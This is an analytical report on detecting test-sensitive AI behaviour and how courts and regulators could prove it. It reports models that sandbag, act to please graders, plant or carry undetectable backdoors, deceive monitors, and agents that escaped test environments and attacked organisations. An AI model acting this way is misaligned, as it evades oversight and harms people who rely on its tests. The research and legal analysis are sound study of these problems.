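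The late version had broken its promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so we cannot conclude that they taught it to lie. The main effect came from the documents about honesty, which made it behave better. It also often wrote that it was choosing what the grader would reward. But in other tests meant to reveal this tendency, the two versions reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. If the transcripts were labeled accurately, the model acted for the grader without mentioning the grader in at least 7 percent of them.

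Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models with known loyalties. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. The first version of their method, which used documents about only one party's preferences, couldn't tell the copies apart. The copy trained to please OpenAI's leadership, for example, assumed that the leadership shared any preference the documents attributed to someone else. Without these models, the researchers might have gone on to use a method that didn't work.

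The contrastive version did much better. The researchers tested each of the three copies against three rival parties on four sets of tasks, and the gap was in the right direction in 33 of the 36 comparisons. All three errors involved the copy trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader instead. The researchers attribute the errors to this copy rather than the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training had been least effective for this copy. That is plausible, but an opposing expert would point out that any failed calibration can be explained away like this.

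### Do the error rates carry over to ordinary models?

A planted trait may be easier or harder to detect than one that arose by accident, so an error rate for one may be wrong for the other. Taylor and colleagues raise this about their own sandbaggers. The red team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it, and searching their chain of thought was useless. A model that had worked out for itself why it should do badly might reveal that it was sandbagging, or it might adapt to resist the investigators. A password-locked model may also be unusually easy to unlock by training, so training, the most successful method in the game, could do worse on a real sandbagger.

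A partial answer is to compare the difficulty of the calibration with that of the real case. Donnelly and colleagues describe theirs as easy in several respects, because their model relies on conspicuous clues and gives a visible sign when it recognizes them. If a detector fails on that model, there is little reason to trust it on a subtler one. The final sandbagging game was probably harder than most real investigations, since a team of experts had built the models to fool the investigators. Its false-positive rate may therefore be higher than the rate to expect when a developer has nothing to hide.

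Researchers can also look for traits that nobody planted directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes tests on two models that Redwood Research had independently trained to cheat for reward. The cheating didn't involve a preferred coding style, but one model had become much more willing to adopt whatever style it believed the grader liked, and its average gap rose from 33 to 86 points. In the other model, which Redwood judged to have learned to cheat less thoroughly, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. These results make it more likely that the method detects a general tendency. However, the researchers acknowledge that they have no known answer to compare with for o3, so the tests give no error rate for that model.

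Testing a detector on ordinary models avoids planted traits but brings back the original problem. Heidari and colleagues tested probes built from Hua and colleagues' contrasting prompts on ordinary models, and the probes scored above 0.7 at the best layers. When Donnelly and colleagues tested a probe apparently built from the same prompts on the § model, its median score was only 0.49. The two studies used different models and chose layers differently. Heidari and colleagues also asked whether a prompt came from a benchmark, which is easy to know, while Donnelly and colleagues asked whether the model had taken it for a test. A developer and an opponent could therefore each quote an accurate figure that suits their case.

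The most convincing calibration would use copies of the model under investigation. Researchers could train some copies to behave differently under test, to varying degrees, and train others on harmless material. They would then give all the copies to an investigator who didn't know which was which. The trait would still be artificial, but the results would apply to the model being investigated. For a commercial model, this would require the developer's cooperation.

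None of this would help much against a developer that hid a trait on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant behaviour that nobody can feasibly detect in certain simple kinds of model, even with full access to the weights. The proof doesn't cover today's language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also shows that investigators with enough examples can reconstruct a hidden trigger if it entered the model only through the labels in its training data. An investigator who suspects deliberate concealment should also look for training records and question the people who ran the training, as prosecutors did with Volkswagen's engineers.

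## Discrimination and toxic-exposure suits: how courts decide from statistics

Courts often have to decide whether a mechanism that nobody can inspect produced a pattern of outcomes. An employer may not disclose why it rejected applicants, and a tumour caused by a chemical usually looks like any other tumour. Judges have disagreed for decades about how much statistics can prove in such cases.

### Grand juries in Hidalgo County

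In 1972 a grand jury in Hidalgo County, Texas, indicted Rodrigo Partida for burglary with intent to rape. After his conviction, he argued that the county discriminated against Mexican-Americans like him when it chose grand jurors. A few appointed commissioners with a lot of discretion drew up the candidate lists. Partida relied mainly on census figures and 11 years of those lists.

In a footnote to *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court compared the number of Mexican-Americans a county had summoned with the number expected from random selection. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1 percent of the county's population, and the county had summoned 870 people. If the commissioners had in effect picked names at random, about 870 × 0.791 = 688 of those people would have been Mexican-American, but only 339 were.

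Random draws vary, and the standard deviation measures how much. For n draws, each with probability p, it is

√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12.

The shortfall of 349 people is therefore about 29 standard deviations. The Court put the probability of a shortfall this large occurring by chance at less than 1 in 10^140. It said that in large samples, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random.

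Lawyers have used this remark as a rule of thumb ever since, but it's vague. A random process strays from its expected result by more than two standard deviations about one time in 22, and by more than three about one time in 370. The Court didn't need to choose between two and three because the gap in its case was 29 standard deviations. The choice mattered more in *Boykins v. Maggio* (1983), another jury case. Of the 670 people called for jury service, 79 were black, whereas a random draw would have produced about 93, a gap of 1.56 standard deviations. Among the 192 who served, the figures were 17 and 27, a gap of about two.

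Small samples cause a different problem. In *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), a prisoner wanted the Fourth Circuit to consider only the jury figures for 1977. The court considered seven years instead, noting that a single year was too small a sample to provide "even a marginal inference of discrimination".

### Who has to explain the pattern

The arithmetic in *Castaneda v. Partida* ruled out chance, but not every innocent explanation. Chief Justice Burger objected in dissent that the Court should have compared the grand jury lists with the people eligible to serve, not the whole population, because Texas grand jurors had to meet requirements such as literacy. The majority replied that even among adults over 25 with some schooling, 65 percent were Mexican-American. A shortfall from 65 to 39 percent would still occur by chance less than once in 10^50 draws.

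The majority ruled for Partida because Texas had failed to explain the pattern. It didn't rest its decision on that figure, because nobody had tested the assumptions behind it at trial. The statistics, together with a selection system that was easy to abuse, gave Partida a prima facie case, which means enough evidence to win if the other side has no answer. The burden then shifted to Texas, which called the judge who had appointed the commissioners but not the commissioners themselves, the only people who could explain their choices. The U.S. Supreme Court stressed that a state might be able to explain similar figures in another case.

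US emissions rules shift the burden to car makers for much the same reason, since the manufacturer has the explanation. An AI developer is in a similar position because it has the training records and the logs of real use. But a shifted burden can require a party either to produce evidence for its explanation or to prove it. In later suits by individual employees, the Supreme Court required the employer only to produce some evidence of a lawful reason, and the employee still had to persuade the court that the real reason was discrimination. An AI developer would have a much easier task under that rule than if it had to prove its explanation.

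### Choosing the comparison

Three months after *Castaneda*, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) showed how easily a statistical case can depend on what the numbers are compared with. The government had accused a suburban St. Louis school district of refusing to hire black teachers. In the first two school years after federal employment law began to cover public employers, the district hired 405 teachers, 15 of them black.

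The government compared this with the share of black teachers in the city and county together. The district wanted to exclude the city, which was trying to keep its own teaching staff half black. The district argued that the city was therefore attracting black teachers who might otherwise have worked in the suburbs.

| Comparison | Black share of teachers | Expected black hires | Actual | Gap in standard deviations |
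|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and county | 15.4% | 62 | 15 | 6.5 |
| County only | 5.7% | 23 | 15 | 1.7 |

The hiring figures are the same in both rows, but they are powerful evidence of discrimination under the first comparison and could be due to chance under the second. The Court sent the case back to the trial judge to decide which comparison was right, and suggested several questions to ask, such as whether black teachers in the city would have preferred to work in Hazelwood. Justice Stevens dissented, pointing out that a losing party can always imagine better evidence. He saw no need to send the case back, because a third of the teachers Hazelwood hired lived in the city and the district had offered almost no evidence of its own.

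Anyone comparing a model's behaviour in a test with its behaviour in real use has the same problem. OpenAI's researchers compared coding models under test with Codex sessions by looking for real decisions that resembled the test cases, and a lawyer for either side could argue for a different selection. The Court thought that records of who had applied to Hazelwood would be "very relevant", because they show how the employer treated the people it could have hired. For a model, the closest equivalent is to give it the same set of requests once with signs of a test and once without.

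Even with better matching, an expert still has to estimate how much of a gap is due to chance. In the invented example, where a model misbehaves in 6 percent of test runs and 12 percent of realistic ones, the gap is 3.3 standard errors if all 500 runs on each side are independent, but only about 1.5 if the calculation allows for repeated scenarios. The *Castaneda* rule of thumb assumes independent draws, so an expert who applied it without asking about repetition would get the wrong answer.

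A pattern across many decisions may also prove little about any one of them. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a study of Georgia murder cases found that defendants whose victims were white were far more likely to be sentenced to death, even after adjusting for many other factors. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid but ruled 5–4 that it didn't show that anyone had discriminated against Warren McCleskey. Death sentences came from many separate juries and prosecutors, each weighing different facts. A claim about a model is closer to Partida's, because the same weights produce every answer. But a customer who complains about a single harmful answer faces a problem similar to McCleskey's, since a pattern across many answers may not explain that one.

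### Toxic exposure and doubled risk

Courts have faced this problem most often in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals. A study may show that a substance causes cancer in some people, but the court must decide whether it caused this plaintiff's cancer.

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 unexposed workers develop a certain cancer, compared with 30 of every 1,000 exposed workers. The relative risk (RR) is 30/10 = 3. About 10 of the 30 exposed patients would have become ill anyway, so the exposure accounts for the other 20. If nothing else distinguishes the patients, the probability that exposure caused any one patient's cancer is 20/30, or 67 percent. In general, if R is the risk without exposure, the risk with exposure is RR × R, and the excess is (RR − 1) × R. Dividing the excess by the total gives

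probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR.

An exposure accounts for more than half of the cases among exposed people only if the relative risk is more than 2. Because civil plaintiffs usually have to show that their claim is more likely than not, some courts have asked for evidence of a doubled risk. The best-known example is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, about children with birth defects whose mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit ruled against the families partly because none of their experts in epidemiology claimed that the drug more than doubled the risk. Two years later, the Texas Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v. Havner*. New Jersey's highest court had already rejected such a threshold in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), an asbestos case, where it treated the size of the relative risk as one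 piece of evidence among others.

The doubling rule has serious weaknesses. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have long argued that the formula gives the right answer only under strong assumptions. It counts extra cases, but exposure can also make people ill sooner. If exposure caused 10 new cancers per 1,000 workers and also made 20 workers ill at 55 who would otherwise have become ill at 65, a study might report a relative risk of 1.5. The formula would then give 33 percent, even though the exposure harmed all 30 patients. The formula also applies an average to every patient, although the chance that a chemical caused a lung cancer may be very different for a heavy smoker and a non-smoker. And if the exposed workers also smoked more than the others, the relative risk would be too high.

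English courts have been more cautious about the rule. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), a woman had died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after working in a factory that had increased her risk by only 18 percent. The formula gives a probability of causation of 0.18/1.18, or about 15 percent, which would have lost the case in Texas. The employer argued that her family had to show a doubled risk, but the UK Supreme Court disagreed and the family won. In mesothelioma cases, English law requires claimants to show only that the employer materially increased the risk, because nobody can tell which exposure started the disease. Several judges were also wary of using epidemiology alone to decide what had happened to one person.

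In the invented example, the model misbehaves 12 percent of the time in realistic runs and 6 percent under test, a ratio of 2. Suppose an unsafe answer harms a customer, who claims that the model would have behaved properly if it had thought it was under test. The formula gives a 50 percent probability that this is true, so the customer would just fail to reach "more likely than not".

But an investigator can rerun the customer's conversation on the model several hundred times, with and without signs of a test, an experiment no doctor could perform on a patient. If the model gives the harmful answer in 60 percent of the ordinary runs and 10 percent of those with test signs, the formula gives (60 − 10)/60, or 83 percent, for that conversation. This removes the need to treat the customer as average. Other difficulties remain, since a sign of a test may convey information beyond the fact that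 the model is being tested, and the developer may have withdrawn or changed the model since the harm occurred.

### *Matrixx*: no bright line for significance

Matrixx Initiatives sold a cold remedy called Zicam. Doctors told the company about patients who had lost their sense of smell after using it, and investors later sued because the company had not disclosed the reports. Matrixx argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant, so no reasonable investor would have needed to know about them.

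In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to make statistical significance a strict requirement. It reasoned that doctors and drug regulators act on weaker evidence, so investors may reasonably care about it too. The Court also said that the mere existence of adverse event reports isn't enough, and that judges should consider their source, content and context.

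In *Matrixx*, the Court was deciding what investors would want to know, at an early stage when judges assume that a plaintiff's allegations are true. It did not lower the bar for proving causation, though lawyers sometimes cite the case as if it had. The Court's reasoning is still sensible for AI tests. A gap of 1.5 standard errors is weak evidence by itself, but it would be considerably stronger if the test repeatedly appeared in the model's chain of thought as the reason for refusing, and if the gap disappeared when researchers removed the signs of a test.

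### Getting the evidence into court

All of this assumes that the court admits the evidence. Evidence is admissible if the jury, or the judge deciding the facts, may consider it, and sufficient if everything admitted, taken together, could support a verdict. A careful study that finds a relative risk of 1.5 may be good evidence that the risk is 1.5 times as high and still not be enough to win. The Ninth Circuit blurred the two questions in the Bendectin case by treating the families' failure to show a doubled risk as a reason to exclude their experts.

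The Supreme Court had used the same case in 1993 to set out how federal judges should screen scientific evidence. The Daubert factors, as lawyers now call them, are whether others can test the method and have done so, whether it has gone through peer review, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. Judges may weigh the factors flexibly and needn't tick every one. Peer review doesn't help much in choosing between the methods for AI models, since much of the work on all three is in company reports and preprints. The other factors separate them better:

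| Daubert factor | Verbalization rates | Behavioural gaps | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others test it? | Yes, by rereading the transcripts | Yes, with access to the model and to records of real use | Yes, with access to the model's activations |
| Error rate | Depends on the rubric; few checks against human raters | Sampling error is easy to calculate; the grader's errors need separate checks | Unknown for ordinary models |
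| Standards | No agreed rubric or counting rule | No agreed test of what counts as comparable use | Researchers often choose the strength by trial and error |
| General acceptance | As a warning sign, but not as a measure of recognition | Comparing two rates is routine; matching the cases is not | As a research tool, but with conflicting results |

Courts screen expert testimony under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which sets four requirements. The expert's specialised knowledge must help the court decide a fact in the case, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, it must come from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026),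 a 2023 amendment added that standard to the rule's text because many courts had been leaving such questions to the jury.

The first requirement is partly about relevance. How often a model says it is being tested is evidence of whether it recognizes tests, the gap between its behaviour in and out of tests is evidence of whether it behaves differently, and steering experiments are evidence of whether recognition causes the difference. A court should exclude expert testimony that offers evidence of one of these as proof of another, however careful the measurement.

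The second requirement concerns how much data the expert has, so repeated scenarios matter to it too. An expert on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have to report the results for all 14 steering directions, not only the strongest one.

The third and fourth are easy to confuse. A linear probe may be reliable in general but useless for a particular model. It may also fail on a new set of prompts, as one did for Donnelly and colleagues, so an expert would have to defend its use in the case at hand.

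A judge would probably admit evidence that a model behaves differently in well-matched test and non-test conditions, because it is an ordinary comparison of two rates and the other side can challenge the matching before the jury. A judge should also admit transcripts in which a model mentions a test, as a record of what the model wrote. But a judge should exclude testimony that a 2.3 percent rate of such mentions means the model recognised only 2.3 percent of its tests, because nothing supports that inference. Steering evidence is the hardest case. It has the best chance of being admitted if it is limited to one model and stated steering strengths, and includes a comparison with random directions and a check of the same method on models with known traits.

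These rules govern federal trials. A US agency holding its own hearing generally doesn't have to follow them, so a regulator could consider evidence that a court would keep from a jury.

### Proposed Rule 707

Most of these measurements depend on labels from AI graders. Rule 702 would apply if an expert used the labels to form an opinion, but it might not if a technician just printed them out and handed them to the court. Proposed Rule 707 was meant to make AI output meet the requirements of Rule 702 even without an expert.

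The advisory committee that drafts the evidence rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department opposed, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Critics then argued that the proposal was broad enough to cover location data and security camera footage, and that the need to pay for technical experts would favour rich litigants. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported that the department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" in a 13-page letter.

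In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it. At that point the rule could not take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) describes a meeting in Boston on 15 October where invited experts had trouble distinguishing "AI-generated" evidence from the ordinary use of software. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). Ontario is moving faster, and a rules committee has sent its attorney general a proposal that would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts they used, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

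The revised draft of Rule 707 is a useful guide to what worries American judges, even if the rule never takes effect. The draft would normally require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. The attached note, which Furman reproduces, suggests asking whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system.

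The note advises judges to reject a system's output in most cases where nobody can explain how the system reaches its results. But it allows the party offering the output to overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by presenting evidence such as validation studies that show a low error rate. This is reasonable for AI graders, because people can relabel a sample of transcripts and show the court how often the grader was wrong. Steering results from a closed model would be much harder to validate, because only the developer can rerun the experiment.

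### The blue bus

Some philosophers and lawyers think courts should sometimes refuse to rely on accurate statistics. Their standard example comes from *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). A bus forced Betty Smith's car off the road at night in Massachusetts, and she couldn't say whose bus it was. Only one company had a licence to run buses on that street, but another bus could have been there. The court held that favourable odds weren't enough. In the version philosophers use, the Blue Bus Company owns 80 percent of the buses in town, an unidentified bus injures somebody, and there is no other evidence. Most people feel the company shouldn't have to pay, although it is 80 percent likely to have owned the bus. But if a witness who is right 80 percent of the time says the bus was blue, most people accept a verdict against the company.

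In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson tried to explain how eyewitness testimony differs from statistical evidence. She argued that a witness says "blue" because the bus was blue, so the testimony has a suitable causal connection to the fact. The company's share of the buses would have been the same whichever bus caused the accident.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher gave a related account in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They call evidence sensitive if a court relying on it would probably not have reached its finding if that finding were false. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably have said so, but the 80 percent figure would still have pointed to the blue company. They think courts should care about sensitivity because of its effect on incentives, not for its own sake. If a court punishes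 people for belonging to a group with a high rate of offending, a member of that group gains nothing by obeying the law.

Frederick Schauer, who defends statistical evidence, replies that all evidence is ultimately statistical. A court trusts a witness because people in similar conditions are usually right about what they see. If two kinds of evidence are equally accurate, refusing one of them only leads to more mistakes. Judge Richard Posner gave another reply in *Howard v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1998), suggesting that a plaintiff who offers only the market share has probably either failed to investigate or found something unhelpful. On that view, there's nothing wrong with the 80 percent figure, but the lack of any other evidence is suspicious.

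DNA evidence is difficult for everyone in this dispute. Courts convict people on DNA matches, which look like bare statistics because their strength depends on how rare the genetic profile is. Thomson could answer that the culprit's body caused the stain, and Enoch, Spectre and Fisher could answer that an innocent suspect would probably not have matched. Both answers are plausible, but they show that whether evidence is objectionable depends on how somebody obtained it, not on the number alone.

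This reasoning supports most tests of AI models, because they measure the developer's own model. If 20 percent of comparable models behave differently under test, using that figure against one developer would be like using the blue company's share of the buses. But a gap measured in the developer's own model is causal evidence in Thomson's sense, because the model's behaviour produced the figures. It is also sensitive if the method has a low false-positive rate, because the investigator would probably have found no gap if the model had behaved the same way in both conditions. Such evidence gives the developer a reason to fix the model, since a fixed model would get a different result.

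An investigator can still lose this advantage by trying many measures and reporting only the most striking one. That approach might have turned up something even in a harmless model, so the evidence would no longer be sensitive. Random controls and an analysis plan fixed in advance protect against this. Test results from an older version of a model also have some of the weakness of market share when used as evidence against a newer version. The objection again applies in full when an investigator has to turn a positive result into a probability.

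### From a positive result to a probability

Suppose a method flags 80 percent of test-sensitive models and wrongly flags 10 percent of others. If it flags a developer's model, how likely is that model to be test-sensitive?

As with sandbagging, the answer depends on how likely it was beforehand, which statisticians call the prior. Take 1,000 models like this one, and suppose first that 5 percent of them are test-sensitive. The method flags 40 of those 50 models and 95 of the other 950. Of the 135 flagged models, 40 are test-sensitive, or 30 percent. If 20 percent are test-sensitive, the method flags 160 of 200 and 80 of 800, and 160 of the 240 flagged models, or 67 percent, are test-sensitive. For a prior p, the general formula (Bayes' theorem) is

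probability = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)).

A flag multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1, or 8, in both cases. People can make the same mistake with standard deviations. If chance would produce a result one time in 22, the probability that chance produced it isn't necessarily 1 in 22.

Only one of the usual standards of proof has an agreed number. For the other two, judges and scholars who have been willing to name a figure have often said around 75 percent for clear and convincing evidence, and 90 percent or more for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Taking 75 and 90 percent for illustration gives:

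| Standard of proof | Probability needed | With a 5% prior (30%) | With a 20% prior (67%) | Prior at which one flag would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Fails | Passes | Over 11% |
| Clear and convincing | About 75% | Fails | Fails | About 27% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | About 90% | Fails | Fails | About 53% |

The substantial evidence test, which courts use to review an agency's findings, doesn't fit in the table because it has no set probability. If an agency had good reasons for a 20 percent prior and for its estimates of the method's error rates, a court might well uphold its finding even if the judges would have chosen a lower prior. A finding that the model was test-sensitive would be hard to defend if the agency's own figures implied only a 30 percent chance that it was right.

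The passing result is also fragile. If the method wrongly flags 20 percent of harmless models rather than 10, the 67 percent falls to exactly 50, and the claim fails. The sandbagging game with ten models shows how hard it is to tell a 10 percent rate from a 20 percent one.

If a second method had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, a second flag would raise a model's probability of being test-sensitive to 77 percent with the lower prior and 94 percent with the higher one. But a probe and a steering direction built from the same pairs of prompts would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second flag would raise the probability much less.

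Nobody knows the right prior for commercial models. Taking it from the record of other developers' models would raise the blue bus problem again, and judges might reasonably refuse to decide a case on that basis. Under the burden-shifting approach in *Castaneda*, a court or regulator could instead treat a flag as a reason to make the developer answer, without first deciding how probable the accusation is. With a 5 percent prior, 95 of every 135 developers who had to answer would have a model that isn't test-sensitive. That could be acceptable if answering meant handing over logs and running a second test, but it would be hard to justify if a flag alone kept the model off the market.

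## The EU AI Act and US state laws: what a regulator would have to prove about a model

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws on advanced AI in California and New York prohibit a model from behaving differently under test. Vehicle law bans a feature of the car, whereas the AI laws mostly regulate the developer, who must assess risks, publish certain documents, report incidents and avoid misleading anyone. As of December 2026, a regulator that found a model behaving differently under test would therefore have to show that the developer tested it badly, made false statements about it or withheld information.

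### What the European Commission can demand

Article 55 of the AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. These companies must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

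The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Article 91 lets it request documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if those aren't enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention activations, which a steering experiment needs. "Other technical means" is probably broad enough to include them, but a company could dispute that. Under Article 93, the Commission can then tell the company to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

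Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can impose a fine for breaching duties under the Act, giving incomplete or misleading answers to a request, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a measure it has requested. A developer that hid its internal test results from the Commission would therefore be much easier to fine than one whose model merely behaves differently under test.

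The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses the problem more directly. Under its safety chapter, companies should run evaluations with external validity, which means the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the evaluation. They should also use at least state-of-the-art methods to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

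The Code regulates methods rather than results, so a developer that used the best available techniques and still missed a sandbagging model would have kept its commitment. To prove a breach, the Commission would have to show that better methods existed and that the developer didn't use them. In the final sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues, for example, training on a correct solution brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. If this training becomes standard practice, a developer that declares a model too weak to be dangerous without trying it will have to explain why.

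### Enforcement so far

The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said the Commission had asked the largest companies how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models after release. She described both as obligations under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The question about monitoring is especially useful here, because monitoring after release would supply half of the data needed to show that a model behaves differently under test.

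The most serious inquiries concern agents that escaped from tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had attacked three organisations. In early November the AI Office sent both companies more questions, and Virkkunen told journalists that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

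It isn't clear whether the Act covers such incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and lawyers dispute how far it extends here (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official has said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

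A case about test-sensitive behaviour could mostly avoid this argument if customers already use the model. Even if the misleading tests took place before release, the company must have evaluated the model properly by the time it sells it. A model that the developer uses only internally would be a harder case.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws impose their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

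| Law | Main duties | Who enforces it | What the enforcer must show | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | A breach, or a failure to cooperate, that was intentional or negligent | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Attorney General | A missing document or report, a broken commitment, or a false or misleading statement | $1 million per violation |
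| New York RAISE Act | Similar, with most incident reports due within 72 hours | Attorney General | Similar | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it tests for catastrophic risks, and then to comply with it. If the developer commits in its framework to testing under realistic conditions and skips those tests, the state can sue without proving anything about the model. Because the developer largely decides what to commit to, it can reduce its legal risk under this part of the law by committing to less.

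The ban on false statements has an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception would usually protect a developer that trusted a misleading test, at least until somebody showed the developer that the test was misleading.

One provision of SB 53 comes close to covering test-sensitive behaviour. It treats it as a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it is excluded. Sandbagging on a test of hacking ability might still count, because that test is designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But the law only requires the developer to report the incident to the state, and doesn't forbid the model's behaviour.

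### How California sued OpenAI

California has already sued a developer, OpenAI, over the safety of its testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served the company with an investigative subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, the office filed a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Its two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

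The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and falsely assured the public that it tested its models under strict control. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". The state uses this alleged behavior mainly as evidence that the company's assurances were deceptive.

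In its lawsuit, California wants changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI says it has been open about the problem and that the state is singling it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

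A lawsuit about a test-sensitive model could follow the same plan. Suppose a developer announces that its model sabotaged research in only 6 percent of safety tests and would do no worse in real use, although its own realistic simulations had shown 12 percent. The state would have to prove that the developer made the statement, had the 12 percent result and misled people, but not that the model recognised the tests or that recognition caused the difference. This makes a false-statement case much easier to win than a defeat-device case, but it wouldn't work against a developer that says nothing or never ran the simulations.

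### Ferrara's proposed definition

Ferrara's *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* would make the behaviour itself the object of regulation. The preprint observes that current frameworks, including the AI Act, don't require developers to compare a model's behaviour in tests and in deployment. It defines a defeat device by three conditions, all of which have to hold for some property π of the model's input:

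1. Discriminator: π is more common in tests than in real use, or less common.
2. Concealed swap: the model behaves differently when π is present, and neither the model nor its operator declares this.
3. Gap: the model does better in the test than in real use on the test's stated criterion.

In symbols, if φ is the score on the stated criterion, the third condition is

average of φ in tests − average of φ in real use ≥ Δ, where Δ > 0.

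In one of the preprint's examples, Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025 to LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. It briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different model to the public. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and revised its rules. An investigator could prove a swap like this by comparing the two model files and asking who submitted them, without a theory of what a model recognises.

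Cases involving a single model are harder because the first two conditions are easier to meet than they look. Suppose 80 percent of test prompts are short, compared with 30 percent of real ones. A model that answers safely on 95 percent of short prompts and 85 percent of long ones would score 93 percent in the test and 88 percent in real use. Prompt length satisfies the first condition, the undeclared change in behaviour satisfies the second, and the 5-point gap satisfies the third, even though the model may only be worse at reading long prompts.

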